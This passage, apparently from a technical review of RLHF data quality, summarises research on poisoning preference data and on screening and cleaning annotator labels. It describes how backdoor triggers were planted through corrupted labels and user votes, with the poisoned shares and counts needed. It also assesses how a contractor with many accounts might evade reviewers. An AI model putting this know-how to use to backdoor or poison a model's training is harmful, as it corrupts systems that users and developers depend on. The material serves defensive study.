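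The proven upper limits on the remaining damage depend on how well the comparisons cover the behaviour a policy might choose. With thorough coverage, the limit is almost proportional to η, the adversary's share, when η is small. With weaker coverage, the limit can fall as slowly as the fourth root of η, so reducing η a hundredfold lowers it only about threefold. The proofs assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, so they don't predict how much damage a real language model would suffer.

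All these results assume that the adversary supplies a fixed share of the labels. If the adversary instead supplies a fixed number while honest annotators keep adding labels on the same subject, the adversary's share falls and so does the damage. Honest labels on other subjects don't necessarily help. In the medicine example, the developer could expand the dataset to a million comparisons without reducing the damage if none of the new ones concerned the medicine.

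### Experiments with poisoned preferences

Poisoning means deliberately supplying training data that makes a model misbehave. Many poisoning attacks create a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

The main early experiments gave attackers different powers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated an annotator who writes prompts and labels the answers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) let the attacker reverse labels but not change text. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker add complete comparisons, including the answers. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker alter prompts and either rewrite answers or swap labels.

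| Study | Attacker's goal | Share poisoned | Policy size (parameters) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% to 10% | 7 and 13 billion | Reward model corrupted at 0.5%, policy at about 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | 5% | 7 billion | 73% of answers longer than the unpoisoned model's |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Praise or criticism of a chosen company or group | 1% or 4.6% | 11 billion | 18 of 24 attempts succeeded |
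| Fu and colleagues | Mentions of a chosen name or topic after a trigger | 3% | 0.5 to 32 billion (22 models) | Mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points |

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, corrupting a reward model took far fewer poisoned labels than planting a backdoor in the policy trained with it. When they poisoned 0.5% of about 42,500 Anthropic harmlessness comparisons, or 212 labels, the smaller reward model preferred the harmless answer only 43% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73%. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74%. But the policies did not reliably acquire the backdoor until the attacker controlled about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 labels. When the attacker targeted a single harmful topic, 3% was enough, though the effect then spread little to other topics.

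The gap probably arises because a reward model can reinforce only the answers that the policy writes. If the policy almost never writes a harmful answer, a corrupted reward model has little to reward. Baumgärtner and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when every attack succeeded where the policy had produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers before reward training. They concluded that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only with mentions that were already that common.

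In their main experiments, the researchers also trained the policy to imitate the attacker's answers. When they instead used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned policy's answers, it rarely chose answers with the planted mentions until most of them contained one. They therefore suggest getting written examples and preference labels from separate sources, so that one attacker is less likely to control both.

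Wang and colleagues found that choosing which labels to reverse made the attack more effective. With selected flips, 73% of the policy's answers were longer than those of an unpoisoned model, compared with 57% for "random" flips. The selected flips also did less visible damage, with 9.9% of answers rated harmful, compared with 13.7% for the "random" flips and 7.4% for the unpoisoned model. The comparison probably understates the advantage over truly random errors, because the "random" flips came only from pairs in which the shorter answer had won. However, the researchers could search the entire dataset for useful labels, which an ordinary annotator can't do.

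Fu and colleagues found that vulnerability tended to rise with size in the Qwen 2.5 family and fall with size in the Yi 1.5 family, so larger models were not reliably safer. They also tested the robust loss that Chowdhury and colleagues designed for randomly flipped labels. An attack meant to make answers less helpful and less harmless lowered the targeted scores by an average of 28.6 points with that loss and 30.0 with ordinary DPO. The robust loss corrects for errors that are equally likely on every pair, so it offers little protection against an attacker who concentrates errors on particular pairs.

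The same paper warns that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, though its fitted curves imply smaller effects for some models. For Llama 3 8B, the curve implies that the chosen name, Tesla, would appear in about 0.25% of answers if the attacker controlled 1% of the data, and in 4.5% if the attacker controlled 3%. But the curves can greatly underestimate the effect. For Qwen 1.5 14B, the curve implies about 6.5% at a share of 3%, whereas the main experiment measured a rise of 65 percentage points.

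### Attacks through users' votes

Some developers also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ordinary users, who don't have to pass an annotator's screening test. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who could write prompts and vote on the answers, but couldn't write the answers. The researchers mixed the attackers' votes with ordinary feedback and trained seven-billion-parameter models on the combined data.

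In one experiment, 200 of 2,000 training examples promoted a false claim about an invented animal. When tested later, the model chose the false claim over a correct statement 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. A similar attack made the model write insecure code in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on such tests would probably have missed the attack.

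False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers than insecure code was to plant in programs. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, the model went back to its earlier answers even when the attacker supplied 40% of the data. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The researchers suggest that insecure code was easier because the model could already write it, and training only had to make it do so more often. This fits the finding that attacks on a reward model work best when the policy already produces the answer the attacker wants.

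The training method also mattered. The results above come from a method that learns from separate good and bad ratings. With DPO, the researchers reported effects of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call these comparable to their earlier results, but the multiple-choice figure is far lower.

Users can also give harmful feedback without trying to poison the training data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines praise and complaints in real chat logs. In one collection, WildChat, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get past a chatbot's safety training, and users praised the chatbot to encourage it to continue. A developer that treated all praise as a sign of quality would reward the model for complying. The finding comes from reading examples, so it doesn't show what share of all praise is of this kind.

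### Whether the share or the number matters

Rando and Tramèr suggested that the attacker's share of the data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Their evidence was that training a policy for two passes over data with 3% poisoned examples produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%. But repeating poisoned examples is not the same as adding new ones, and they didn't vary the amount of honest data.

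Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to predict text. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

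They found the same pattern when they trained finished chat models on example answers. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In all these experiments, however, the attacker wrote text that the model learned to imitate. An annotator who supplies preference labels usually has to choose between answers that the model wrote. Hillel and colleagues studied users' votes, which are closer to preference labels. In their tests on false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34% to 73%.

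These results are easier to reconcile if honest labels dilute an attack only when they contradict it. Honest annotators never use the attacker's trigger, so their labels provide little evidence about how to respond to it, and adding more of them won't necessarily weaken a backdoor in the reward model. The medicine example has no trigger, so every honest label about the medicine counts against the attacker.

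The policy's training might still depend on the share. If the trigger appears in only 0.5% of practice prompts, training has few chances to reinforce the harmful answers that now score well. This would explain why Rando and Tramèr could corrupt the reward model with 212 labels but needed ten times as many to change the policy. None of these studies tested this by varying the number of honest labels across both stages of RLHF.

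Whether an attacker must corrupt a fixed percentage of labels or a fixed number matters a lot to large developers. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Corrupting 5% of those would take 71,000 labels, or about 3,500 hours of work at three minutes each, while corrupting 212 would take one person 11 hours.

### Whether a real annotator could do it

To create the backdoor that Rando and Tramèr describe, an annotator has to put the trigger into prompts. Annotators wrote their own prompts for Anthropic's dataset and for Llama 2, so they could have done this. Project Lily's contractors judge conversations that users have already started, so they can't add a trigger. The attack also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts when it trains the policy. OpenAI used a separate set of prompts for that step when it trained InstructGPT, so the policy would probably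 never have been trained on prompts containing the trigger.

Annotators who can't choose prompts have to wait for useful ones. If the developer assigns tasks at random, someone who labels 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons will see about six that concern the medicine. But developers often send technical questions to specialists, which improves honest labels but gives each dishonest specialist more influence. Suppose four pharmacists share the 600 comparisons equally, and the honest ones pick the better answer 75% of the time. One pharmacist who always picked the worse answer would reduce the share of labels favoring the better answer to 56%, and two would reduce it to 38%.

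Controlling 5% of a large project is harder. If ten thousand contractors all did the same amount of work, it would take 500 of them. But one person can operate several accounts. An account manager told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of the manager's accounts. Someone with 40 active accounts would control 8% of a project with 500 accounts.

Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels. Wang and colleagues object that a reviewer might notice a strange trigger word that keeps appearing in one person's prompts. Harmful prompts alone wouldn't look suspicious, because developers collect them deliberately for safety training. The labels might not stand out either. An annotator who judges 3,000 comparisons and reverses 212 of them raises their own error rate by at most about seven percentage points, and honest annotators often differ by more than that. The attack's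 success therefore depends heavily on how carefully the developer screens annotators and their labels.

A lone contractor is unlikely to create a backdoor in a large model through preference labels alone. They could more realistically distort what the model learns about a narrow subject, especially if only a few specialists label that subject. People who write example answers may be more dangerous than people who compare them, because the model imitates their text directly. The contractor who told 404 Media about deliberately choosing the worst answers did not describe trying to create a backdoor or targeting a particular subject.

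### Annotators who lie to get their way

Some annotators might lie to make the model reflect their own views, rather than to make it fail. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case with tools from voting theory. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do.

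One of their examples has two annotators and two possible answers, which could be a balanced email and a stern email to the landlord. Dora cares only about firmness and Emil only about politeness. The balanced email scores 0.5 on both qualities, while the stern one scores 0.75 for firmness and 0 for politeness. The developer estimates each annotator's preferences from their labels and trains the policy to write the email with the higher average value.

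| | Balanced email | Stern email |
|---|---|---|
| Real value to Dora | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Real value to Emil | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Value that Dora's false labels imply | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average after Dora's lie | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If Dora and Emil are both honest, the policy writes the balanced email. Dora can change that by pretending to dislike politeness. Dora has no real preference between two equally firm emails but tends to pick the ruder one. The developer then concludes that the balanced email is worthless to Dora, and the policy writes the stern one. Dora's benefit rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while Emil's falls from 0.50 to 0.

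This kind of lie would be hard to detect because Dora's labels are consistent with one another and look like those of someone who sincerely dislikes politeness. If Emil responds by pretending to dislike firmness just as much, the two emails tie, and the developer can no longer tell that the balanced one would serve them better.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with one existing method for combining different people's preferences, a single lying annotator can make the policy almost worthless to everyone. The liar claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, and training then favors that feature at the expense of what people do value. This is a worst case, because the proof requires each honest annotator's preference to be mild compared with the one the liar claims.

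A developer could try to remove the incentive to lie by using a strategyproof method, in which no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, but the resulting policy may benefit annotators less overall. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s, a strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners must always follow one particular voter. (If the rule can use chance, it may also mix different voters' choices with contests between two fixed options.) Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that RLHF has the same problem. In the worst case, any strategyproof method gives k annotators only 1/k of the total benefit that the best policy would give them.

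Resisting manipulation conflicts with serving everyone's preferences. Suppose each of 40 annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Following one annotator produces a total benefit of about 1, while the shared second choice produces nearly 40. To find that compromise, the developer has to know how much annotators value their second choices, and annotators can exaggerate this.

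The researchers propose a partial solution based on medians. The developer estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and trains the policy cautiously to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. An annotator already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. The remaining benefit from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more labels, provided the labels cover the full range of possible policies.

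The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently. In the example, the policy could then write an email that was as firm as possible and as polite as possible, so Dora's and Emil's preferences would not conflict. The method also needs enough labels from each annotator to estimate that person's preferences separately.

Another weakness of the median is that it ignores how strongly a minority feels. In the college admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant was worth 1.2 on average, but the median is −1 because most users found it a slight nuisance. The proof that the method approaches the best policy relies on the median being close to the average, which is false for lopsided preferences like these, however many annotators the developer hires. A few users couldn't easily change the result by exaggerating, but the students who need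 the money couldn't easily change it by reporting honestly either.

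## Screening annotators and cleaning preference datasets

Most defences against bad labels compare an annotator's labels with those of the developer's staff, other annotators or a model. They can therefore fairly reliably catch annotators who guess, but they are poor at distinguishing a mistake from an unpopular opinion.

### Entry tests

It is cheapest to reject annotators before they label anything. OpenAI asked candidate annotators for InstructGPT to flag sensitive text, rank answers, write replies to sensitive prompts, and list the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. It set soft pass marks of 75% agreement with its researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, found no comparable details for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

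Meta screened annotators for *Llama 2* with four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. Candidates then had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of a second set of questions, agree with its staff on more than 26 of 31 others, and write at least six answers with an average score above 4. The 31-question test was strict enough that someone who agrees with the staff 90% of the time in the long run would pass it about 81% of the time, and someone who agrees 80% of the time would pass only 23% of the time.

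In fifty minutes, an annotator could make about 17 comparisons at three minutes each. That is little time to spend on screening if annotators stay for months, but a lot if most candidates fail or the project pauses after two days, as Katya's did.

There is little evidence that entry tests improve labels. InstructGPT's unscreened labellers agreed with each other more often than its screened ones. A personality questionnaire probably wouldn't help either, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. A test also measures ability rather than how carefully people will work when they are paid per task. Someone who rents a screened account hasn't taken the test.

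### Guidelines and calibration

Anthropic gave its early crowdworkers little guidance, and said it "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful (quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025). OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for InstructGPT, but had labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. If the more helpful of two answers contained a falsehood, the correct label could therefore differ between these two stages.

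*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how NVIDIA improved agreement between annotators. Scale AI managed about 1,000 annotators, who scored answers on five-point scales. Their agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.465 at first. After NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how to judge difficult cases, such as answers to unclear prompts, kappa rose to 0.706. It reached 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the samples on which annotators still disagreed widely.

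Clearer guidelines explain only part of this rise. When three annotators disagreed strongly, Scale added two more, and NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed best. Selecting labels this way raises agreement even if nobody judges better. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar labels would always produce perfect agreement. The effect in HelpSteer2 was smaller because the scales had five points and most samples had only three annotators.

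Guidelines can also target a known bias. NVIDIA told annotators to judge an answer's substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of the annotators' written justifications mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic qualities. This shows that annotators knew which reasons to give, but those reasons may not reveal what caused the preference, since someone who prefers an answer for its length may sincerely describe it as more complete.

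### Gold items

A gold item is a comparison with a known answer that the developer mixes into ordinary work. Suppose the developer wants to dismiss people who guess, and honest annotators get 25% of ordinary items and 5% of easy ones wrong. The table gives the results of four possible tests.

| Gold items | Correct answers needed | Honest annotators dismissed | Guessers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary | 13 | 10% | 13% |
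| 40 ordinary | 26 | 5% | 4% |
| 60 ordinary | 37 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 13 easy | 10 | 0.3% | 5% |

To dismiss fewer than one honest annotator in a hundred, the developer needs about 60 ordinary gold items, which cost $240 at $4 each. They make up 6% of the work for someone who makes 1,000 comparisons, but 30% for someone who makes only 200. If gold items are 6% of the work, a guesser would supply 940 worthless labels before finishing the test. An honest annotator who took the test every week for 50 weeks would have a 31% chance of failing at least once, so a single failure is a better reason for a closer look than for dismissal.

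Thirteen easy gold items screen annotators about as well as 60 ordinary ones and take up only 1.3% of 1,000 comparisons, but they don't test whether an annotator would notice a subtle bug. Annotators who paste everything into a chatbot will usually pass. So will a saboteur who reverses labels only on comparisons about one medicine, unless some gold items are about that medicine.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, with clear answers and the same format as ordinary tasks. If there are too few, annotators who talk to each other could work out which questions keep coming up. To find candidates cheaply, the researchers picked the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. In most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choices matched the existing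 labels on more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. Experts should still check the selection, or annotators may lose money for disagreeing with the reward model's mistakes.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, including two gold items. Half the participants saw gold items that looked like any other task, and the rest saw gold items that contained an instruction to pick a particular answer.

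| Type of gold item | Accuracy on other items, passed both | Accuracy on other items, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary-looking gold items separated good annotators from worse ones somewhat better, although 45 people per group is a small sample. Two items are also a poor basis for dismissing an annotator, because people who failed still got 81% of the other comparisons right, and someone who guessed would pass both items a quarter of the time.

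### Second reviewers

For HelpSteer2, at least two people reviewed every annotation, and Scale removed work by annotators whom it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Altogether, NVIDIA and Scale excluded about half of all annotations. At that rate, if each annotation cost $4, three usable ones would cost about $24, not counting any pay for reviewers.

Reviewers also look for annotators who use AI. Cox obtained a document with rules for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. The rules ban AI detection tools such as GPTZero as unreliable, and reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and not reveal what made them suspicious, because contractors could then hide their AI use more easily. Signs of AI use include repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast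 work.

The advice about patterns is sound. Suppose one annotator in ten uses AI, and a given clue appears in the work of 80% of AI users and 20% of everyone else. An annotator whose work shows the clue has only a 31% chance of being an AI user. Three independent clues of this strength raise the chance to 88%. But clues are often related, since a practised writer may be both quick and fond of em dashes. If reviewers keep their reasons secret, a falsely accused contractor cannot answer the accusation.

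A preference label alone gives reviewers little to check except how long the annotator took. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA therefore asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators could search the internet but could not use language models. Such a ban keeps human judgments independent, but it may reduce accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that people working alone curated data less well than people with AI tools, particularly on objective tasks.

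Reviewers can also estimate how often an annotator is paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator judges a share η of comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. The annotator then agrees with an expert at the rate

(1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how strongly the annotator and the expert lean towards the same answers. If each would choose the firm email to the landlord 75% of the time, c is 0.25. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons agrees 60% of the time. To tell these two apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction, the expert would have to check about 4,100 labels.

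Real datasets contain clearer pairs, but the researchers calculate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined. They point out that a developer who could afford that much checking could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

They suggest showing annotators some comparisons twice. If attentive annotators contradict themselves 5% of the time, about 110 repeats are enough to distinguish the same two people. This advantage holds only if annotators have stable views. If attentive annotators repeated their choices only 68% of the time, as in the study of chatbot memory, the developer would need about 1,900 repeats.

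### Paying for quality

A bonus for passing gold items gives annotators a reason to be careful, but it may have to be very large. In the earlier example of comparisons paying $1 each, honest annotators earned $20 an hour and guessers $180. If half the pay depends on passing the 60-item test, guessers still earn about $94 an hour. The bonus would have to be about 93% of the pay to make guessing less profitable than honest work. An honest annotator would then have about a one in 130 chance of losing $930 after 50 hours' work. The threat of dismissal is more practical, provided that guessers can't open another account.

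*How Humans Help LLMs* compares a fixed bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with the annotator's measured score. The researchers ask how far each scheme leaves the developer from the result it could get if it saw the annotator's effort directly. With n monitored labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(n × ln n) for a fixed bonus, and 1 / n for steadily rising pay

Increasing the number of monitored labels from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with a fixed bonus, and to 25% with rising pay. The shortfall shrinks less with a fixed bonus because annotators can reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass, and a more precise test lets them do this with a smaller margin. These theoretical results assume that annotators know the rules, dislike risk and can adjust their effort freely. The Prolific experiment doesn't test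 these results, because the researchers offered everyone the same bonus.

### Peer prediction

When nobody knows the correct labels, a developer could pay annotators for agreeing with each other, but simple agreement is a bad basis for pay. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful and honest annotators classify 90% of answers correctly. An annotator who calls every answer harmless would agree with an honest annotator 82% of the time, as often as two honest annotators would agree with each other.

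Peer prediction, which economists have studied since at least 2005, pays annotators only for agreement that carries information. In Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh's 2013 version, an annotator gains when their label matches a colleague's on the same item and loses when it matches the colleague's label on an unrelated item. An annotator who labels everything harmless gets as many matches on unrelated items as on shared ones, and so earns nothing.

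| Annotator and colleague | Match on same item | Match on unrelated items | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 82% | 70% | 0.12 |
| One calls everything harmless | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| One guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both copy the same chatbot | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The last row assumes that the chatbot is as accurate as an honest annotator. Two people who copy it earn more than twice as much as two who judge for themselves, because the scheme pays for agreement whether it comes from copying or from knowledge. It also pays less to people with unusual tastes, so they can earn more by predicting what others will choose. *How Humans Help LLMs* makes a similar objection to comparing annotators' labels in preference work, where people can legitimately differ. Peer prediction is better suited to factual questions, such as whether a link works.

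### Weighting labels by reliability

A developer doesn't have to choose between accepting an annotator's labels and throwing them away. It can estimate each person's flip rate, from gold items or with the Dawid–Skene method, and weight their votes accordingly. If errors are independent and each answer is equally likely to be correct beforehand, the best weight is

ln[(1 − ε) / ε]

An annotator with a 5% flip rate gets a weight of 2.94, one with a 25% flip rate gets 1.10, and one who guesses at random gets zero. The first would therefore outvote two annotators with 25% flip rates, but not three.

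Weighting costs almost nothing once the developer has the estimates, but those estimates are often imprecise. If an annotator gets 5 of 20 gold items wrong, the plausible range for their flip rate runs from about 9% to 49%. Estimates from easy items also overstate how reliable people are on hard ones. A saboteur who reverses only labels about one medicine would still receive nearly full weight on those labels.

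### What filtering removes

The last step is to delete suspect labels or whole comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA collected three to five labels per comparison from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. It dropped a comparison if any annotator found neither answer valid. Otherwise it kept the three labels that agreed most closely, or discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points on the preference scale. Weighted kappa was 0.890 in the finished dataset, which excludes the labels and comparisons NVIDIA discarded.

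The main objection to such filters is that they remove minority views and hard cases along with mistakes. If 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, keeping only the three most similar of each comparison's five labels cuts B's share from 30% to 16% and makes every comparison look unanimous.

Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree removes hard pairs disproportionately. Suppose three honest annotators independently label each pair, with a 5% error rate on the easy half of the dataset and 45% on the hard half. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, it keeps 86% of the easy pairs but only 26% of the hard ones, so hard pairs fall from half the dataset to 23%. In 35% of the remaining hard pairs, all three annotators chose the wrong label.

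Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA allowed ratings in HelpSteer2 to differ by up to two points because disagreement can reflect personal preference as well as error. Their filter removed only about 10% of samples. Removing annotators can also change the verdicts, as it did in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed.

A developer can reduce the damage by removing annotators who fail clear gold items, rather than removing labels that lose a majority vote. Annotators with unusual tastes can still get clear gold items right, for example by recognising a broken link. The developer can then send contested comparisons to specialists, or keep the conflicting labels and use a reward model that can represent the disagreement.

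### Whether cleaning improves the model

Higher agreement is useful only if it leads to a better model. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model on several datasets. The one trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, against 73.9% for Anthropic's data and 66.1% for the first HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 also had newer answers and different prompts, and training on ratings used a different method from the usual one for preference labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning.

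*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) applied 13 automated cleaning methods to four existing datasets, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on each version with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The most successful method used a committee of six public reward models, and either removed a comparison or flipped its label when more than half of them disagreed with the label.

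| Dataset | No cleaning | Committee, remove | Committee, flip | Methods that raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8 of 13 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3 of 13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6 of 13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5 of 13 |

Cleaning can improve the final model, but it lowered the score in 30 of the 52 tests. Removal by committee majority was the only method that helped on all four datasets. It also helped in 26 of 28 further tests with other training algorithms, including all four that used a robust loss.

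Flipping labels usually did worse than removing the comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee had marked as unreliable and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping a label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the labels were already correct. Part of the benefit of removal therefore comes from deleting comparisons that weren't worth paying to label.

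The gains were less consistent with four other language models. Removal by committee raised the score in all eight tests on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. NVIDIA had already filtered HelpSteer2, so it probably contained fewer errors that the committee could find.

These results are also somewhat biased towards the committee, because one reward model is evaluating data that other reward models selected. If they all favour long answers, for example, the cleaned data will produce longer answers and the evaluating model will score them higher. GPT-4o also preferred the answers from models trained on the committee-cleaned data, but it may have the same bias. The researchers checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human judgments on 50 prompts and found high agreement, which is reassuring, but the check covered only Anthropic's data.

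Yeh and Li compared each cleaned dataset with the larger original, so their results account for the labels lost in cleaning but not for the cost of gold items, reviewers and repeated labels. At $4 a label, three usable annotations cost $24 under HelpSteer2's exclusion rate. The same $24 would buy single labels on six different pairs, and none of these studies tested which option produces the better model.

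## Getting more from each human label

A developer can keep its human annotators and use compute to get more from their answers. In active selection, a model chooses which comparisons the annotators see. This helps because a reward model that has learned from 500 labels that people prefer plain emails to effusive ones learns very little from one more label of that kind. The developer can also update the models after each batch of answers, before the next comparisons are chosen.

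The timing of labels limits a developer's choice of questions. Offline RLHF fixes every question in advance, while periodic RLHF allows changes between rounds and online RLHF allows them after every batch. Some writers use "online" more loosely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to any method that collects further labels adaptively, including periodic RLHF.

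### How Google DeepMind's method works

Asghari and colleagues combined online RLHF with active selection. Their policy was a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, already fine-tuned on example answers. Each cycle used a batch of 64 prompts.

1. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. It picks each token from the five most likely ones, so the answers vary.
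2. An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicts which answer would win in each pair. The algorithm selects the pair on which their predictions vary most.
3. The annotator, simulated in this study, chooses between the two answers.
4. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
5. The policy learns from the labelled pair, and from the answers that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest.
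6. The policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 new prompts, which nobody labels, and learns from the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring answers.

Differences between the outputs of the ensemble's networks show where the reward model lacks evidence. The networks all use the same internal state of the language model, so they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each has a random part that never changes and a part that learns. Where there are plenty of relevant labels, the learning parts correct for the random ones and the outputs converge, but elsewhere they continue to differ.

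The table shows invented predictions from four such networks.

| Pair of emails to the landlord | Predicted chance that the first wins | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm or effusive | 74%, 76%, 75%, 75% | 75% | 0.7 points |
| Two nearly identical firm emails | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Firm or threatening | 20%, 80%, 30%, 70% | 50% | 25 points |

The algorithm would select the threatening email for labeling. A simpler rule that selected the pair closest to 50% could waste labels on the nearly identical emails, where people have no real preference. In one of the study's examples, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

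Online training also tends to collapse after a while, so Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to the term P(Y preferred to Z) − 1/2 in the policy update. With a nudge of 0.01, for example, an answer with a 75% chance of being preferred gets a push of +0.26 instead of +0.25, and the other answer gets −0.24 instead of −0.25. Stopping early or learning more slowly also avoided the collapse, but produced a worse policy. The nudge may help because making one bad answer less likely makes other answers more likely, including some that are worse.

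### The tenfold saving and the thousandfold forecast

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Online RLHF with randomly chosen pairs also beat offline RLHF, though by a smaller margin, so active selection explains only part of the gain.

The study's larger claim is that a million labels would do the work of a billion, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation. For each method, the researchers fitted the curve

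w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate against the starting policy, n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 labels, it reaches a thousandfold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. With a ratio of 1.8 the gain would be about 230-fold, and with 2.5 about 3,500-fold.

The forecast also extends the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the study's 200,000 training prompts could provide. The formula assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If offline RLHF levels off below that, even a billion labels might not match the new method. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, reasonably treats the measured gain as solid within the simulator but is more cautious about the thousandfold figure.

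### What real annotators would change

The simulated annotator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose at random with Bradley-Terry odds, so it sometimes picked the response it had scored lower. But its labels had no errors from fatigue, changing standards or bad faith. The trained reward model also assumed Bradley-Terry odds, which fit these labels better than they would fit human ones. The same simulator judged the final win rates, so the study shows how quickly the method learns the simulator's preferences, not whether people would like the results.

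Annotators might err more or less often on the selected pairs than on random ones. They would see fewer near-duplicates, and so guess less often. But the ensemble's predictions may differ most on specialised answers, which people also find difficult. Suppose the flip rate is 25% on random pairs and 30% on selected ones. A tenfold gain would then shrink to about sixfold under the (1 − 2ε)² rule for nearly even pairs.

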